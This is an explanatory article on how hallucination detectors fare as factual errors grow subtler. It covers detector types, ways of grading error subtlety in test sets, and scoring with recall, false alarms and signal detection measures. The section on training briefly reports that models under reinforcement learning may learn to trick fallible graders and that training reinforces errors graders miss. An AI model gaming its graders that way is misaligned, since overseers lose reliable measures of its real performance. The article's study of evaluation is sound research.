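# How hallucination detection accuracy changes as factual errors become more subtle

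## What hallucination detectors do and what makes an error subtle

A hallucination is a statement in AI-written text that is false or that the given source does not support. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write hallucinations in the same fluent and confident prose as everything else, so readers can't recognize them by style. A hallucination detector is any system that reports whether a text contains a hallucination. Many detectors are themselves language models. Detectors tend to catch gross errors more often than slight ones, though not in every study, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on how the study defines "slight".

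### One source, five summaries

Suppose a detector has to check summaries of this short, invented report:

> In 2021, doctors in Arden tested the drug Velotine on 240 adults with migraine. Patients who took it within an hour of the first symptoms had attacks about two hours shorter than usual. Patients who took it later had no benefit. The trial included nobody under 18.

Here are five summaries that a language model might write:

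- Correct: "In a 2021 trial, Velotine shortened migraine attacks by about two hours in adults who took it within an hour of the first symptoms."
- Gross error: "In a 2021 trial, Velotine cured diabetes in adults who took it within an hour of the first symptoms."
- Wrong year: the correct summary, but with "2022" in place of "2021".
- Missing condition: "In a 2021 trial, Velotine shortened migraine attacks by about two hours in adults."
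- Unsupported conclusion: the correct summary, followed by "so it will help teenagers as well".

A good detector passes the correct summary and flags the other four. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, distinguishes statements that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. The report contradicts the claims about the diabetes cure and the year 2022. It leaves the conclusion about teenagers undetermined, since the trial included none. The summary that omits the one-hour condition is harder to classify. It could be read as a fair shortening, or strictly as a claim about adults in general, which the report contradicts for everyone who took the drug late. Even so, a patient who relied on it could take the drug three hours into an attack and get no benefit.

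Detectors also differ in what they return. Some give one verdict for the whole text, some mark the faulty words and some judge each claim separately. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across these formats, because detecting that a text contains an error is a different task from locating the error.

### Checking with and without a source

Grounded checking means comparing a text with a supplied source. The detector must read closely and set aside its own knowledge. If a later trial showed that Velotine works in teenagers, the conclusion about teenagers would be true, but it would still count as a hallucination under grounded checking because this report does not support it. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) likewise instructs an AI model acting as evaluator to count a fact as hallucinated if only outside knowledge supports it.

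Models sometimes fail to set their own knowledge aside. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person's name, so that a model had to go against its own beliefs to grade correctly. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while that of GPT-5, from 2025, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost vanished when the researchers swapped in an answer that the model believed, which suggests that the conflict with its beliefs caused the errors, not the format of the task.

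In closed-book checking, the detector has no source to check a claim against. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version in which the detector receives only the claim, without the question that prompted it or the text around it, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is true. "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" should score close to 1. The model must have learned the fact in training precisely enough to detect a small deviation. If its training data did not cover the Velotine trial, the detector has no basis for judging whether the trial took place in 2021 or 2022.

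Many systems combine the two settings by searching the web or a database for evidence and then doing grounded checking against what they find. The search often helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, did much worse on some sets of scientific claims without retrieved evidence. But a search can also return noisy or irrelevant documents, which Vazhentsev and colleagues note lead to both missed errors and false alarms.

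Detecting errors can be hard even with the evidence at hand. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on two tasks. The models checked factual passages from memory, and they checked logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools) against the instructions and tool outputs in the logs. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. The best English score was 84.9% on the factual passages, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 72.4% on the logs, from GPT-5.4. The logs are longer and an error can occur at any step, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much having a source helps.

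### Four families of detector

An AI judge is a general language model instructed to act as a detector. It receives the instruction, the text and usually a source, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. The wording of the instruction matters. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), the judge must first list the core factual claims in an answer, then mark each one "Yes", quoting the evidence for it, or "No". The score is the share of claims with support. AI judges need no special training, and they work with closed commercial models because they handle only text. However, every check requires a call to a large model.

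Entailment models decide whether one text follows from another. Developers train them on many labelled pairs of texts, which usually produces a specialised detector far smaller than a frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time). Given the Velotine report and the summary with the wrong year, an entailment model should return a low score. *InFi-Check* (2026) lists detectors built for this kind of checking, including AlignScore, FactCG and MiniCheck. MiniCheck's developers trained it on synthetic pairs of documents and claims. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), they showed in 2024 that a model this small could match GPT-4 at the task.

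However, a passage on the right topic can mislead an entailment model. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the passages that a language model had to answer from, so that none of them contained the value the model would give from memory. In 35 cases the model gave the remembered value anyway and cited a passage that lacked it. An entailment model gave these claims a higher average score (0.329) than the claims that really came from the passages (0.214), and overall it separated the two groups no better than chance. Thirty-five cases are few, but three other entailment models also did no better than chance when they compared each claim with all the passages.

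Claim pipelines split a text into small claims and check them one at a time. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the three phases as extracting the claims, retrieving evidence and classifying each claim. From the summary with the unsupported conclusion, a pipeline might extract "the trial took place in 2021", "Velotine shortened attacks by about two hours in adults who took it within an hour" and "Velotine will help teenagers". Only the claim about teenagers should fail. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known pipelines that differ largely in how they split text. FActScore breaks biographies into statements that each contain one piece of information. SAFE also rewrites vague references and drops claims it classes as irrelevant, and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. These choices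 determine which claims are checked and how they are worded. If the splitter cuts "who took it within an hour" from the claim about shorter attacks, the pipeline itself introduces an omission.

An AI judge or a small trained model can do the checking. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* splits claims into units of at most 25 words, checks each with a compact model in the style of MiniCheck, and searches the web only when that model's result is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the company's o3 model to list the claims in an answer, then used o3 with a web browser to check them in batches of ten and mark each true, false or unsure.

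The last family uses a language model's internal signals, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to each word. Other methods train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets and found that detectors using hidden states generally beat those using word probabilities. Their own detector, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the words in a claim, separately for each of the model's middle layers. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true, and a regression combines these probabilities into one score. All these methods require access to a model's internals, which closed commercial models don't offer.

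A related method, which needs only a model's answers, asks the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "Flickering" hallucinations, which change between attempts, from "Ghost" hallucinations, which the model repeats. The method can detect Flickering errors but not Ghost errors, because the repeated answers agree. No family of detectors is best in every setting. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Internal and uncertainty signals did better on school mathematics than a method that alters keywords in the question, while checking against evidence became highly competitive once a reference was available.

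### Why missed errors matter in training

Developers use detectors to grade other models and to help train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An error that the grader misses does not lower the model's score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that training reinforces the errors that the grader accepts, so the average reward can rise while real performance falls. Amatya and colleagues found a similar problem in one training method, which rewarded any claim supported by evidence, even if it was irrelevant. The trained model included claims unrelated to the request in 36% of the biographies it wrote.

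Graders at the leading companies make mistakes too. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured factual errors with an AI grader that had web access, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. OpenAI also warned that models in reinforcement learning may learn to trick fallible graders. If graders regularly miss a certain kind of subtle error, training with them cannot discourage it.

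### What "subtle" can mean

Subtlety is how hard an error is to notice, and researchers grade it in several ways. The simplest is to count how many words changed. The summary with the wrong year differs from the correct one by a single digit. But a small edit can also reverse a statement's meaning. Replacing "shortened" with "lengthened" changes the claim to one that the drug makes migraines worse. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of this type, a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects an Ebola vaccine that it approved in the source article.

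An error can also be subtle because its meaning is close to the truth, or at least plausible to a reader. Changing 2021 to 1021 alters only one digit, but the error is obvious. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), models from Llama 3 70B to Qwen3.5-397B caught 71–98% of altered percentages in company finances but only 49–86% of altered dollar amounts. The paper's explanation is that the percentages had changed by 30% or more, often to absurd values, whereas a 12.8% change to one of Boeing's cost figures still looks normal for the industry.

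Some errors are hard to detect because checking them takes several steps, called hops. Suppose a summary adds that patients who waited ninety minutes also had shorter attacks. The report doesn't mention ninety minutes, so a detector has to work out that ninety minutes is more than an hour, place these patients in the group that took the drug later, and connect that group with the sentence about no benefit.

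Other errors are harder to notice because the text around them is accurate. The summary with the unsupported conclusion is a partly supported claim. Its first 24 words are accurate and only the last seven are wrong, so a detector that scores the whole sentence at once may miss the error. An omission is different because it adds no text for a detector to flag. To catch the missing condition, a detector has to start from the source and check what the summary leaves out.

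These meanings need not put errors in the same order, as the four faulty summaries show:

| Summary | Words changed from the correct summary | How far the meaning moves | What a detector must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross error | Seven replaced by two | Very far: another disease, and a cure | Compare the result with one sentence |
| Wrong year | One | One year | Compare one date |
| Missing condition | Ten removed | Far for patients who take the drug late, not at all for the others | Notice what is absent |
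| Unsupported conclusion | Seven added | Unknown: the report has no evidence on teenagers | Establish that nothing in the report supports it |

The missing condition changes the most words of the four errors, but it may well be the hardest to detect. The order of difficulty also depends on the detector. A detector that has the report can catch the wrong year with one comparison. Without the report, it might still reject the diabetes cure as implausible, but 2022 is as plausible as 2021.

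Test sets often mix these meanings under one label. Qiu and colleagues put large numerical errors and obvious mismatches of people or places in their "obvious" tier, while their "subtle" tier holds slightly wrong attributes, implied relations and invented details that are hard to verify. A score on "subtle" errors therefore means little unless the study explains how it graded them. People also don't always agree on what is an error. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector found 54.3% of the hallucinations that both human annotators had recognised in implicit financial claims. The annotators' agreement on such claims was only 0.451, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of a detector's apparent weakness on very subtle errors may be doubt about whether there was an error.

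### Four basic measures

In a hypothetical test, a detector checks ten summaries of the Velotine report. Five are correct, each in its own wording. The five faulty ones are the four in the table and the one with "lengthened". The detector flags the summaries with the diabetes cure, "lengthened" and the wrong year, and mistakenly flags one of the correct summaries.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 60%.
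- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts that it wrongly flags: 1 out of 5, or 20%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty texts (60%) and the accuracy on correct texts (80%), which gives 70%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right. Three of the four flags are right, so precision is 75% and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

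Unlike plain accuracy, balanced accuracy gives faulty and correct texts equal weight, however many there are of each. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) caution in *Hallucination to Truth* that the usual classification scores can mislead when one kind of text far outnumbers the other. LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection of documents and claims with human labels, ranks detectors by their balanced accuracy averaged over eleven datasets.

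*GauntletScore* points out that very different detectors can have the same accuracy. One that flagged all five faulty summaries and three of the five correct ones would also score 70%. The 70% also doesn't show which errors the first detector failed to flag, which in this example were the missing condition and the conclusion about teenagers.

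## Building a test set graded by subtlety

To find out which errors a detector misses, a researcher needs faulty texts graded by how hard the error is to notice, along with correct texts for comparison. Researchers can grade an error by how they made it, which detectors missed it, or how human readers judge it. Published grades don't always predict which errors a new detector will find hard, often because of how researchers built the test set.

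### Grading by construction

The simplest way to get errors of graded subtlety is to create them, as Qiu and colleagues did for HaluCheck, the test set behind their study of fourteen models. Natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, whereas the location of a planted error is already known. The researchers took correct English and Chinese passages from Wikipedia and question-and-answer collections, and had three open models (Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) falsify them. The models moved facts from one person or place to another, changed numbers and dates, or invented details.

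Each instruction specified how subtle the error should be. For an obvious item, the model had to use unrelated names or make large changes to numbers and dates. For a moderate item, it had to pick substitutes from the same category, which a reader would need outside knowledge to catch. For a subtle item, it had to use closely related names, small changes to numbers or dates, and made-up context. All three models then scored each item for quality, and the researchers kept it only if every score passed a threshold.

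The fourteen models checked these passages from memory. Their average recall was 87.5% on the obvious tier, 76.7% on the moderate tier and 81.6% on the subtle tier, with "uncertain" again counting as half. The subtle tier therefore came out about five points easier than the moderate one. The sample items that Qiu and colleagues print suggest a reason:

| Tier | Subject of the passage | Changes |
|---|---|---|
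| Obvious | Red Axes, a music duo | Israeli to Norwegian; 2010 to 1985; Tel Aviv to Reykjavik |
| Moderate | Tina Datta, an actress | Indian to Bangladeshi; Hindi television to Marathi; *Uttaran* to *Naagin*; *Bigg Boss* 16 to *Bigg Boss* 13 |
| Subtle | "There! I've Said It Again", a song | David Mann to Bob Russell; 1941 to 1942; early 1945 to late 1945; Victor 20-1637 to Victor 20-1638; 29 weeks to 28 weeks; an invented citation of *Variety* magazine |

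Every swap in the song passage is small. Few people could say from memory whether a 1945 record had the catalogue number 20-1637 or 20-1638. But the passage contains five swaps and an invented citation, and a detector that catches any one of them is scored as correct on the whole text.

If a detector catches each error independently with probability p, it catches at least one of n errors with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, that probability is 30% for a text with one error and 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) for a text with five. A detector that misses most subtle errors could therefore still score well on the subtle tier if the texts in it contain several errors each.

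This explanation is possible, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it. The number of swaps did not depend on the tier, because they chose at random whether to swap 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and numbers. However, the pipeline for Wikipedia passages had an extra prompt for subtle items, which added false details on top of the swaps. One extra error per passage could change the order of the three recalls. Suppose every passage had three swaps and each subtle passage also had one invented detail. The recalls would then correspond to catching about 50%, 38% and 35% of individual errors, a steady decline.

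However, the models also had to locate each error, and their score for this was lowest on the moderate tier too, at 39.5%. If extra errors were the only cause, the subtle tier should have had the lowest score. The two measures overlap, though, since the researchers counted every error in a missed text as missed. The swaps are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that never learned about this song will probably miss them all. And the invented sentence, in which *Variety* credits the song's "unique modulation" for its long success, may simply sound odd.

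*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) used another purpose-built test set, with factual errors at three levels of severity, and here detection did improve with severity for every detector tested. The detectors use a model's internal signals and were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random faulty text a more suspicious score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On the most severe errors, the best detectors reached 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and only 0.65 in counting. If one tier of a test contained more mathematics than the next, the difference in their scores would reflect subject as well as severity.

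### Grading by detector failure

A researcher can test errors on detectors to find out which are hard to catch, rather than predict which will be. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,000 medical questions whose correct answers came from research papers. For each question, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a false answer about as long as the true one. Three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then acted as filters. Each was given the question and both answers, but not the research passage, and chose the answer that seemed more accurate.

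A false answer went into the "hard" tier if all three filter models picked it, "medium" if two did, and "easy" if one did. If none did, the generator tried again, with feedback on what had made the answer easy to spot. An entailment model also screened out false answers that meant the same as the true one.

In the main test, a detector saw one answer at a time and judged whether it was a hallucination. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 0.844 on the easy tier, 0.758 on the medium tier and 0.625 on the hard tier. All fourteen models did worse on hard answers than on easy ones. The table gives results for seven of them, and its last column shows how much F1 fell from easy to hard when the detector also received the research passage behind the question.

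| Model | Filter model? | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fall from easy to hard | Fall with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.337 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.290 | 0.166 |
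| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.307 | 0.158 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | No | 0.600 | 0.379 | 0.264 | 0.336 | 0.191 |

Without the passage, the filter models fell by 0.33 to 0.35, while the other eleven models fell by 0.20 on average. Part of this difference is circular, because an answer is in the hard tier only after GPT-4o mini, among others, took it for the truth. GPT-4o mini's poor results on that tier are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for other models.

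Circularity can't account for everything, because Llama3-Med42-8B was not a filter model and still fell by 0.336. Some of the other eleven scored so low on easy answers that they had little room to fall. OpenBioLLM-Llama3-8B, for example, went from 0.494 to 0.483. Models trained on similar text probably also share many gaps in their knowledge, so an answer that misleads three of them will tend to mislead others.

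The results with the passage help separate these causes. When given the passage, the filter models' scores fell by only 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as those of the other models in the table. This fits how the filter worked. The three models had voted without the passage, so the hard tier collected questions whose answers they did not know, and supplying the passage removed that disadvantage. The smaller decline that remained is more relevant to grounded checking.

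Choosing test items that models get wrong has other side effects. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to filter easy items out of language tests. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the choice of filter could change how the models ranked. In smaller experiments on two tests whose items people had written to defeat a particular model, every model's score fell, and the targeted model's fell most. Filtering also kept a disproportionate share of the items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

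One of MedHallu's hard items shows that an error can seem subtle because the correct answer is disputed. The question is whether visual loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. According to the item's source paper, older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover vision in the weak one. The false answer is that the loss is permanent without early treatment in childhood. A model might accept this because it has learned the common medical view, and a doctor who had not read the paper might do the same.

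Pandit and colleagues also tested whether the false answers that detectors miss are closer in meaning to the truth. They generated 50 false answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how similar each group was to the correct answer. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which compares vectors representing two texts and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The groups that detectors missed averaged 0.715, and those they caught averaged 0.696. The difference of 0.019 is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but probably too small to be much use for grading single answers.

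Their example about liver cancer suggests that errors are also harder to detect when the reason given for them sounds plausible. The correct answer is that small, well-differentiated tumours of this kind are not early cancers, and all the false answers claim that they are. The detectors missed the false answers that gave the tumours' smaller size as the reason, but caught those that gave their "high histological grade". Both groups reverse the truth in the same way, so the difference in detection probably comes from the reasons.

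When no attempt fooled any filter model, the researchers kept the false answer most similar to the correct one and labelled it easy. That label makes sense if "easy" means easy for these filters, but the easy tier therefore includes some answers that the researchers chose for their similarity to the correct one.

### Grading by human judgement

People can grade errors without consulting any detector. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 texts that six models from 2023 had written from supplied sources: answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of local businesses. Annotators marked the hallucinated words and sorted them into contradictions of the source and unsupported additions, which the dataset calls "baseless information". They also labelled each one as evident or subtle:

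- An evident contradiction is a clear factual error that a reader can verify without much context. In one example, a summary has 500 injured people flown to hospital when the source has most of them going by road.
- A subtle contradiction shifts the meaning, often through a word with other implications. A review complains that a restaurant is always crowded, and the description places it "in a crowded area".
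- An evident addition is a fabrication, such as a divorced couple who "later reconciled".
- A subtle addition goes beyond the source with inferred details or opinions. A recipe tells the cook to stir in onions, and the model's version has "cooked onions".

The boundary between evident and subtle hallucinations is sometimes hard to see. One example of a subtle addition gives a bar's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm every day, when the source mentions only a happy hour. The added times are as specific as any fabrication. Two annotators labelled every text, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole texts and 78.8% of marked passages. These figures measure agreement on whether and where a text contains a hallucination, and agreement on the evident and subtle labels may well be lower.

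In 2024, Niu and colleagues found that detectors, including GPT-4-turbo, located evident errors better than subtle ones. A newer detector gave a different result on the same labels. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a small model to hide each word of a text in turn and look for a match in the source. If the best match is weak, the detector flags the word. They tested it on answers and news summaries and measured recall by the share of hallucinated characters that it flagged:

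| Human label | Answers to questions | News summaries | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident addition | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle addition | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident contradiction | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle contradiction | No examples | 18.3% | 18.3% |

With both kinds of text combined, the detector did slightly better on subtle errors than on evident ones. It did far better on additions than on contradictions, by 60 points or more. Yamada and Arase suggest that additions match the source weakly because they often have no counterpart there, while contradictions usually have a close one. In one source, a pharmacists' association opposes certain laws, but the summary says it urged them. The surrounding words are so similar that the detector matched "urged" with high confidence and did not flag the error. The human labels do not reflect this difficulty, because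 a reader who compares the two sentences will notice a reversal more easily than this detector does.

The combined figures also hide opposite results in the two tasks. Recall was 12 points lower for subtle additions than for evident ones in summaries, but about 4 points higher in answers. The detector did far better on answers, which supplied 84% of the text in subtle additions but only 68% in evident additions, and this raised the combined score for subtle additions. The figure for subtle contradictions deserves little weight because it is based on only 339 characters, or some 50 to 60 words.

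Human graders can also record what a reader would need in order to notice an error. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied journalists' mistakes rather than AI hallucinations, but their grades would work for both. They sorted the errors in 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei into categories such as wrong names, opposite words and wrong units. Then they planted errors of the commonest kinds in about 1,100 articles by replacing words or numbers, and graded the results by hand:

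- Some errors are detectable from the surrounding text alone. In one article, a chain with 306 shops in 2015 had "decreased" to 693 by 2019.
- Others also require knowledge of the world. One article has a banker working for President Obama where the original has President Trump.
- The hardest are difficult to detect even with such knowledge, such as a figure of 31% that should have been 24%.

Detecting most of the planted errors required world knowledge. Without any source, GPT-5.4 and a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters did best on errors that the context reveals and much worse on those that require world knowledge. But both models detected wrong units and wrong orders of magnitude fairly well even when the context did not help. Iwamoto and colleagues think this is because such errors often lead to implausible values, which a model can reject using common sense.

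Unlike a label such as "subtle", these grades explain why an error is hard to detect. But they apply to closed-book checking. A checker with the original article could verify the President's name or the 31% in one comparison, so a test for grounded checking needs grades based on how much work it takes to compare a text with its source.

### Putting the set together

The first step in avoiding these problems is to put only one error in each text. All the errors in a series should be of the same type and in the same place, so that only the property under study changes. For the Velotine report, the correct summary limits the benefit to "adults who took it within an hour of the first symptoms". Three faulty versions could replace "an hour" with "a year", "a day" and "two hours". Each contradicts the report, which found no benefit for patients who took the drug later than an hour after symptoms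 began, and each is closer to the truth than the last. If recall fell across the three, the number and position of the errors could not explain the drop.

Every faulty text also needs a correct version that lacks its one small error but is otherwise identical. The two texts form a minimal pair. If a detector flags only the faulty text, it has probably reacted to the error. If it flags both, it may be reacting to something else in the passage, and counting the flag on the faulty text as a success would be misleading. HaluCheck contains minimal pairs, but its smaller evaluation set never includes both members of a pair, so scores on that set are based on faulty passages and correct passages about other subjects.

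The twin should go through similar editing, since a detector might otherwise learn to recognise traces of the rewriting model. Qiu and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity was almost the same for faulty and correct passages in Chinese (16.74 and 16.67) and about 10% higher for the faulty ones in English (12.14 and 11.05). They concluded that the editing left no visibly unnatural traces. A false fact can itself raise perplexity somewhat, so the English gap need not come from clumsy wording.

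A more direct control uses two kinds of edit. A label-flipping edit makes a true claim false, such as by changing "an hour" to "two hours". A label-preserving edit changes the wording but keeps the claim true, such as by changing "an hour" to "sixty minutes". A detector that flags both edits is reacting to the change in wording.

Next, people have to check that each planted error is really an error. When Iwamoto and colleagues inspected their altered articles, they found 30 that contained no factual error. In one, the program had replaced "the Americas" with "North America" in a list of regions where a company did business, which left the statement true. A detector that correctly passed this article would be marked as having missed an error. In another 75 articles, the error was too easy to find because a reader could spot it from bad grammar or from the replaced word alone, as in a financial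 period "from April to April".

Wrong labels of the first kind are especially likely in the subtle tier, because the closer a replacement is to the original, the more likely it is that both are true. If 10% of the subtle texts contained no error, a perfect detector would have a recall of 90% on that tier, and the shortfall would look like an effect of subtlety. Qiu and colleagues had people inspect 100 items from each part of HaluCheck. About 98% of the changes to factual passages were valid in both English and Chinese. For the logs of AI agents, 92% of the changes were valid in English and 84% in Chinese.

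A human baseline measures how well people detect errors when they read a mixture of faulty and correct texts without labels, under the same conditions as the detector. Checking labels doesn't measure this, because the checker already knows where the error is supposed to be. HaluCheck has no human baseline. Qiu and colleagues explain that annotators would have to find subtle factual errors and trace long agent logs on their own, which is far more demanding than confirming a known error. Without a baseline, it is hard to judge whether a recall of 81.6% on the subtle tier is poor or better than most readers could manage. The share of readers who miss an error would also provide a grade of its subtlety that doesn't depend on any detector.

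The last step is to test the detectors on natural errors. Belikova and Rykov distinguish three origins of errors. Natural errors come from models doing their normal task. Semi-natural errors also come from the model, but the researcher makes them more likely, for example by withholding the text needed to answer a question. Synthetic errors are created directly by the researcher and reflect the method used to create them, so good performance on them may not carry over to natural errors.

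The Japanese newspaper study found a wide gap of this kind. GPT-5.4's F1 for locating the wrong words was 52.0% on articles with planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real errors from the published corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge and follow more complex patterns. The real errors had also got past the newspaper's editors, so they were probably harder to detect than the average mistake in a draft.

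Natural errors take a lot of expert work to collect. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers under review. They worked without seeing any detector's output, which avoids the circularity of MedHallu's tiers. The researchers could generate synthetic hallucinations for training, but the experts found only 20 natural ones. With 20 errors, each one caught or missed changes recall by five percentage points, and dividing them into three tiers would leave six or seven in each.

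*OptArgus* (2026), which deals with errors in the mathematical models that AI systems write for optimisation problems, combines the approaches by using a clean set, a set with one planted error per item, and a natural set of 6,292 items that may each contain several interacting errors. The planted errors test whether a detector can find a particular fault, and the natural set tests whether it still works on real output. Experts labelled the natural items only by broad category, partly because neighbouring subtypes were hard to tell apart consistently. Fine grades of subtlety would probably be hard to label consistently too.

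HaluCheck calculated the correlation between all fourteen models' scores on its synthetic data and their scores on natural data. The natural data consisted of 400 texts from three existing datasets and 693 agent logs from a fourth. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Part of HaluCheck | Correlation for accuracy | Correlation for recall |
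|---|---|---|
| Chinese factual texts | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| English factual texts | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| English agent logs | 0.17 | 0.87 |

For factual texts, models that do well on HaluCheck generally do well on natural errors too. The correlation is noticeably weaker for English recall than for accuracy, and the tiers use recall. For agent logs, accuracy on the synthetic set barely predicts accuracy on the natural one. One possible reason is that thirteen of the fourteen models scored within seven points of each other on the synthetic logs, leaving little variation to correlate.

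Even a high correlation here supports only the comparison between models. The natural texts had no tiers, so these results can't show whether the errors labeled subtle in HaluCheck resemble the natural errors that detectors miss. To test that, researchers would need to grade the natural errors by the same rules and check whether recall changes in the same order.

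## Scoring a detector so that a decline can be read

Suppose a detector flags 80% of the gross errors in a test and 60% of the subtle ones. It may be worse at telling subtly faulty texts from correct ones, or it may have flagged fewer texts in the subtle tier whether or not they were faulty, perhaps because those texts were plainer or came from another source. Recall alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the false-alarm rate in each tier usually can.

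### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory models a detector as giving each text a suspicion score and flagging every text above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the typical scores of faulty and correct texts. (Some papers use "sensitivity" to mean recall, which is a different quantity.) Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more texts of both kinds but doesn't help it tell them apart.

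*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which use a function z to convert a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 80% has a z of 0.84, and 20% has a z of −0.84.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate). A detector that can't tell faulty texts from correct ones has a d′ of 0.
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means that the detector is reluctant to flag.

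The table shows one result for a gross tier and three possible results for a subtle tier.

| Hypothetical result | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross tier | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Subtle tier: sensitivity falls | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Subtle tier: threshold rises | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 76% |
| Subtle tier: sensitivity and threshold both fall | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% |

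If recall falls from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, the detector has become worse at separating the texts. If the false-alarm rate also falls, to 8%, d′ hardly changes, and the main difference is that the detector needs stronger evidence to flag a text. In the last row, the detector separates the texts less well but flags more of them, which keeps recall at 80%, so a study that reported only recall would miss the decline.

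The value of c can change even when the threshold does not, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups of scores, and this midpoint falls when subtle errors get lower scores. In the second row, c rises to 0.29 although the detector flags correct texts as often as before. For a single detector, the false-alarm rate shows a threshold shift more clearly. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of when models apply a user's preferences, uses a similar rule of thumb: hits falling while false alarms rise suggests lost sensitivity, and both rising together suggests a change in readiness to respond.

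Each tier therefore needs its own correct texts, which minimal pairs provide. If all tiers share one set, they also share one false-alarm rate, so the results can't show whether that rate changes between tiers.

Thresholds can move a long way in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The judges could always see the review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its choice, and whether each review named its restaurant. Without the names, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed accounts. Recall stayed at 99–100% throughout, but false alarms, the share of correct recommendations that were rejected, rose from 39% to 60%. The judges' threshold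 for rejecting a recommendation had dropped, while d′ did not fall (it was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most detailed ones).

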